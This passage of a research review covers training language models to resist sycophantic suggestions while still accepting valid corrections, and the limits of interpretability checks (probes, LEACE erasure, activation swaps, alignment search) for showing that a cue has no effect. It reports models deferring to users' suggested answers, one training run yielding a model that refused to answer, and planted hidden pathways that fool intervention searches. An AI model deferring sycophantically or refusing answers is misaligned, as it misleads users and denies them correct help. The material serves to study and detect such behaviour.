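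The comparison may also understate how well RMCT works. When the researchers ran it with its developers' settings, it lowered the rate of switching to the cued answer from 65% to 36%, but in the developers' logs the rate fell to about 14%.

### Rewarding correct answers

Unlike consistency training, training that rewards correct answers can also fix a model's mistakes on clean prompts, but it needs an answer key. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on two-option questions with claims such as "90% of people choose X". The claim was right exactly half the time, so a model that always followed it or always opposed it would have been 50% accurate.

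A correct answer earned 1 point, with these adjustments:

- If the claim was wrong, a correct answer earned a bonus of γ₁, and following the claim cost γ₁.
- If the claim was right, a correct answer earned no bonus, and a wrong answer cost γ₂.

Wang and colleagues argue that the best policy under this reward is to ignore the claim. With two options, this is exactly true only if γ₂ = 2γ₁. Following a wrong claim instead of answering correctly loses 1 + 2γ₁ points, while rejecting a correct claim loses 1 + γ₂. If the first loss is larger, an unsure model does best to favor the other option.

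After training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on test questions from new subjects rose from 77.0% to 84.4% when the prompt contained no claim, from 83.8% to 91.9% when it contained a right claim, and from 70.1% to 83.3% when it contained a wrong one. Right claims raised accuracy about as much as they had before training, and wrong ones lowered it less. But on the validation questions, wrong claims still lowered the trained model's accuracy by 12 points and right ones did not raise it, so it is unclear whether training made the model selective about which claims it followed.

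When Wang and colleagues trained the model only on wrong claims, the share of answers it kept after seeing a wrong claim rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, but the share it kept after seeing a right claim fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. This suggests that the model had learned to oppose claims.

The training's effect on other cues varied. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.6% on questions with a false claim of expert support, and from 45.9% to 85.0% on questions with a distracting remark that favored the wrong option. However, the paper gives identical starting accuracies for the distracting-remark cue on its validation and test sets, which may be a copying error. The training did not reduce sensitivity to the order of the options.

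### Learning when to accept a correction

A trainer can also reward a model for changing its answer when it should. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two language models argue about trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. They trained one version only on cases of resisting a wrong answer, another only on cases of accepting a right one, and a third on a balanced mixture. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B on new dialogues.

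| Training | Other speaker is wrong | Other speaker is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Models trained only to resist accepted almost no useful corrections. This training did not help the 70B model keep its correct answers, partly because some runs produced a model that refused to answer. It did help an 8B model keep its correct answers, but that model also stopped accepting most corrections.

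The balanced 8B model seemed to decide by comparing how plausible it found the two answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether it would switch, using the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the proposed one. A model that decides this way can benefit from a correct suggestion that it would not have produced itself, but it will still fail when the wrong answer seems more plausible.

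Besides plausibility, a model should consider how reliable a source is. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained models on two-answer problems in which a source contradicts the model and states how often it is right. If the model's answer is right with probability p and the source is right with probability r, the model should switch only if r is greater than p. For example, it should accept a source that is right 75% of the time if it is 70% sure of its own answer, but not if it is 80% sure.

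Preference training on such examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%, while training it to imitate the correct responses gave only 50%. BCT also works by imitation, which may help explain why changing its targets failed, although the tasks were quite different. After preference training, however, the model relied on what the source said about itself. When an independent audit contradicted the source, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training.

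### Losing the ability to update

Most training against sycophancy omits such examples, and it can make models less responsive to evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving a reason, then tested whether the models would correct wrong answers when shown a relevant note.

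On a fact-checking dataset, the training made Llama 3.1 8B abandon correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but the model also corrected wrong answers 53.7 points less often. On questions about obscure people and works, the same model improved on both measures. Training on both goals together reduced the conflict, but 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset still failed to improve on both.

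The four models had at most 8 billion parameters, but a similar link appears in much more capable ones. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer that differed from the model's own and was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source, such as a textbook. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%.

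Opus 5 may have been more confident in its answers. But when Shapira and colleagues told models not to defer to users, the models also became less willing to follow credible sources, even though the instructions did not mention such sources. In two open models, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights that they had selected using only examples of sycophancy. The models then deferred to users less often, but also accepted fewer correct answers from experts, reference works and tools.

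## Checking inside the model that a feature has no effect

A user's suggestion at the end of the prompt influenced Llama 3.1 8B almost as much after ACT as before it, but a test that always put the suggestion before the question would have missed this. Checks inside a model can sometimes reveal such a dependence when the test prompts do not, but each kind of check can also mislead.

### What a clean test record shows

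Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. A higher rate would make this result even less likely, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million such questions a day would fail about 1,000 times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

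The bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. If 1% of real prompts put the suggestion at the end and no test prompt does, the model could follow all of those suggestions and fail ten times as often as the bound allows. The trials must also be independent. A hundred rewordings of each of 30 questions make 3,000 trials, but they provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate questions, because a model often succeeds on most versions of a question or fails on most of them.

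For many cues, a tester cannot tell from a single answer whether the cue influenced the model, because the model may choose the cued option by mistake even without the cue. Suppose it does so 5% of the time. With 3,000 runs with the cue and 3,000 without it, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, roughly ten times the bound for failures that a tester can recognize individually.

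### Probes and erased directions

A probe can find information that the model does not use. The layer where a probe works best is also not a reliable guide to where the model uses the information. *LEACE* (2023) removed information about parts of speech from BERT, one layer at a time. The removal harmed the model's word predictions most at layer 11, but probes detected parts of speech best at earlier layers.

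A probe's failure to find information about a suggestion could in principle be more informative, because if a layer's activations contained no such information at any token, later layers could not use it. But one probe's failure shows only that this kind of probe cannot find the information. A more flexible probe might find it, or might just memorize its training examples.

LEACE, a method for erasing a feature from activations, gives a guarantee that covers every *linear* classifier, meaning one that computes its score as a weighted sum of the activations. For the usual loss functions, such a classifier can do no better than it would if every example had its group's average activations. If prompts with and without the cue have the same average activations, the classifier therefore does best by ignoring the activations altogether. The converse also holds, so equal averages are exactly what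 the guarantee requires. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations and μ is its average. W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable, P keeps only the directions that then correlate with the cue, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

Suppose a model's second activation holds a useful quantity that averages zero. Its first activation holds the same quantity plus the cue's contribution, which is +1 or −1 equally often. If the quantity is 3 and the cue contributes +1, the activations are (4, 3). Setting the first activation to its average would give (0, 3). LEACE uses the correlation between the two activations to estimate what the first would be without the cue, and gives (3, 3).

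Nonlinear computation can recover a feature that LEACE has erased. Suppose an activation is 0 when the user suggests nothing and either 2 or −2, equally often, when the user suggests B. Its average is 0 either way, so LEACE would not change it. But a later layer could compute its absolute value and tell exactly when the user suggested B. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear recovery without damaging other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated.

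*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies to all the examples together, not to each task label separately. This may explain a result from the *LEACE* experiments. After the researchers erased gender from BERT's activations on short biographies, the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

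Equal averages can also hide a difference in ranking. Suppose a score is always 0 without the cue, while with the cue it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both averages are 0, but the score is higher with the cue 90% of the time.

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers can erase it at every layer and measure what changes. They must work from the first layer to the last, because each erasure changes the activations in later layers. In LLaMA 30B, erasing parts of speech this way raised the average prediction error from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.62. An older, less precise method raised it to 3.16, which would have exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

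A developer could do the same with suggested answers in a model trained to ignore them. If erasing the suggestion reduced how often the model followed it by more than erasing random directions did, the training must have left a way for linearly readable information about the suggestion to influence the answer. If erasing it made no difference, the suggestion could still influence the answer nonlinearly.

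### Swapping activations

An interchange intervention copies activations from one run of the model into another, and can test one part of the model at a time. For example, a researcher could run the same question with "I think it's B" and with "I think it's C", so that every token in one run has a counterpart in the other. The researcher has to copy only part of a layer to learn more than an output test shows, because copying a whole layer at every token would just reproduce the other run's next-token prediction.

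An unchanged answer can be misleading if the model has a backup route. Suppose the model follows the suggestion whenever either of two attention heads passes it on. Replacing one head's activations in the cued run with those from a clean run doesn't change the answer, because the other head still passes on the suggestion. Copying one head's activations from the cued run into the clean run does change the answer. If the model instead needs both heads, only the replacement in the cued run reveals the effect of a single head. Swapping in both directions can therefore catch effects that one direction would miss.

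Effects can also cancel out, as in the network whose extra parts added x and −x. If one attention head raises the score of the suggested answer and another lowers it by the same amount, the model's answer does not depend on the suggestion. But it might if an unusual prompt or further training weakened one of the heads.

A swap can also create a state that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a disk. Suppose two activations, plotted as a point, always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in this disk, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, at a distance of 1.41.

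Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods produced activations outside the natural range. This is harmless if it does not affect later layers. But it can also trigger computation that the model never performs on real prompts, so that the swap produces the expected answer through a process the model does not normally use.

### Searching for the right directions

Researchers often don't know which activations to swap, because a network can spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method for finding the right directions in activation space automatically.

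They illustrate the problem with another network for AND. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

unit 1 = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input

unit 2 = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input

output = unit 1 + unit 2 − 1.8

and answers "true" if the output is above zero. All four ordinary answers are correct. Now take (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source. If unit 1 represented the first input, copying it from the source should make the answer "true". But unit 1 is 0.60 on the source and unit 2 is 0.94 on the base, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the answer is "false".

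The network has rotated its two inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the units back gives two new coordinates, each equal to one of the inputs. Copying the first coordinate from the source and then rotating again by 20 degrees gives units of 0.60 and 1.28. The output is then 0.08, and the answer is "true", which is correct.

DAS finds such a rotation by gradient descent. It uses the same loss as IIT but changes only the rotation, not the network's weights. Geiger and colleagues applied it to a small network trained to judge, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With the best rotation, every swap had the effect predicted by an algorithm that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. With the best group of individual neurons their search found, only 60% of swaps did.

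A perfect score can still lead to the wrong interpretation. In a BERT model, DAS found directions that seemed to represent whether one word implied another, as "taxi" implies "car". A second search showed that these directions were almost entirely made up of separate representations of the two words, so the model may not have computed the relation at that point.

### When the search can find anything

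DAS can only rotate activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied searches that can also bend and stretch the space of activations in any reversible way. They prove that, without a limit on this transformation, or *map*, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
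- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the artificial states that swaps create, which no ordinary input produces. The map must return the activations from ordinary inputs unchanged, but it can send artificial states to any activations. Infinitely many sets of activations lead to each answer, because a small enough change in activations does not change the answer. The map can therefore work like a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, sending each artificial state to activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

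In experiments, flexible maps found such matches even in networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues studied the task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. They tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names, and flexible maps matched it perfectly to untrained Pythia language models with random weights.

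They also used IIT to train a network to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)" by working out the two parts in parentheses separately. A rival algorithm, "b and (a or c)", always gives the same answer. When the search used a rotation, swaps at the second layer fit the true algorithm perfectly and the rival about 75% of the time. When it used a flexible map, the difference almost disappeared, so the search could no longer identify the algorithm they had trained into the network.

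One remedy is to use only linear maps when there is reason to think that the network represents the variable linearly. Another is to test the map on new kinds of data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match failed for a randomly initialized network with 410 million parameters but remained perfect for the trained version. Researchers can also report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is acceptable.

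Limiting the map helps but does not solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can connect unrelated features. Suppose one activation, g, is −1 for a sentence about a man and +1 for one about a woman. Another, n, is −1 before a singular verb and +1 before a plural one. A linear map can replace them with the coordinates g and n − g. For "the man" these are (−1, 0), and for "the woman" they are (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from the woman's sentence to the man's gives (1, 0), which translates back to g = 1 and n = 1. The model now predicts a plural verb, so gender appears to affect verb number, although n was −1 in both sentences.

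Sutter, Yao and colleagues found maps of this kind in Pythia-1B, using only a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar map seemed to locate the carried 1 in two-digit addition. But deleting both coordinates reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model evidently did not need them. Deleting random pairs of directions left accuracy at 99.1%.

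The same error could easily occur with a suggested answer. A model that can quote the user's suggestion must represent it somewhere, and other directions control which letter the model outputs. A linear search could combine a direction of each kind and make the suggestion appear to influence the answer when it has no effect.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often searches use such false routes. In four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, they planted pathways that were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to artificial states. In a task about "he" and "she", when the planted pathways visibly affected individual neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful swaps relied mainly on them. The distance between the swapped activations and natural ones did not help identify these false successes.

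Liu and Chen therefore developed a check on later layers. It restricts each later neuron to the range of values it takes on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the swap's effect disappears. The check worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual.

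In the same models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps relied on unusual activity in individual neurons. This is reassuring about standard swaps, but the check would have missed almost all of the better-hidden pathways. Also, when a search in Qwen2.5-7B was limited to less important directions, about 30% of its successes on one task were suspicious.

A flexible search is of little use for confirming that a cue has no effect, because it can find an apparent effect in almost any network. A limited search that finds nothing is better evidence, but it can miss an effect that takes a nonlinear route.

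### A protocol for one cue

Suppose a developer has trained a model to ignore suggested answers and wants to check the result. The developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. Before testing, set the largest effect that will count as none. For example, a suggestion may raise the rate of the suggested answer by at most 1 percentage point.
2. Swap activations between prompts with different suggestions, at every layer and in both directions, to look for parts of the model that still carry an effect above the limit.
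3. Search for prompts that restore the effect, varying the suggestion's wording and position.
4. Repeat the swaps at random locations of the same size in the same layers.
5. Train a copy of the model further on ordinary data and repeat steps 2 to 4.

Step 1 is possible for any model, and it determines how many runs the output tests need. If the model chooses the suggested option 5% of the time both with and without the suggestion, about 6,000 independent runs under each condition give an 80% chance of showing that the effect is below 1 percentage point.

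The tests should also use the finished model and its complete answers. Gupta and colleagues found that the answer implied by a model's first output token differed from the answer it then wrote on up to a fifth of prompts. They had trained adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. Merging these into the main weights, with some rounding, changed the results of 48 of 51 trained models by more than a tolerance the researchers had set beforehand.

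Researchers can carry out step 2 on open models of moderate size with current tools. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions. But checking individual heads is much easier than checking combinations. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads and more than 500,000 pairs of heads, so a thorough search for backup routes quickly becomes impractical. Usually only the developer of a commercial model has access to its activations. Developers can intervene in these models, as Anthropic did when it suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5.

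Step 3 is partly possible. The adaptive attacks of Shah and colleagues worked on models with up to about 20 billion parameters. A developer could train a similar attacker but reward it for finding prompts where changing the suggestion changes the answer. The developer would have to prevent the attacker from adding valid evidence for the suggested answer, since a good argument should be able to change the model's answer. A failed search would not prove that no such prompt exists, because a better attacker might find one.

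The random comparisons in step 4 are easy to run wherever researchers can intervene on the model. Without them, a developer could mistake general damage from an intervention for evidence about the cue. The *LEACE* experiments included such comparisons in models with up to 30 billion parameters, and Gupta and colleagues patched random heads for the same reason.

Step 5 needs no new technique, but it takes more compute for larger models. Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can increase cue following even in models that never had consistency training, so a developer should give the original model the same further training and compare the two models. The developer would also need to repeat the checks after any later update.
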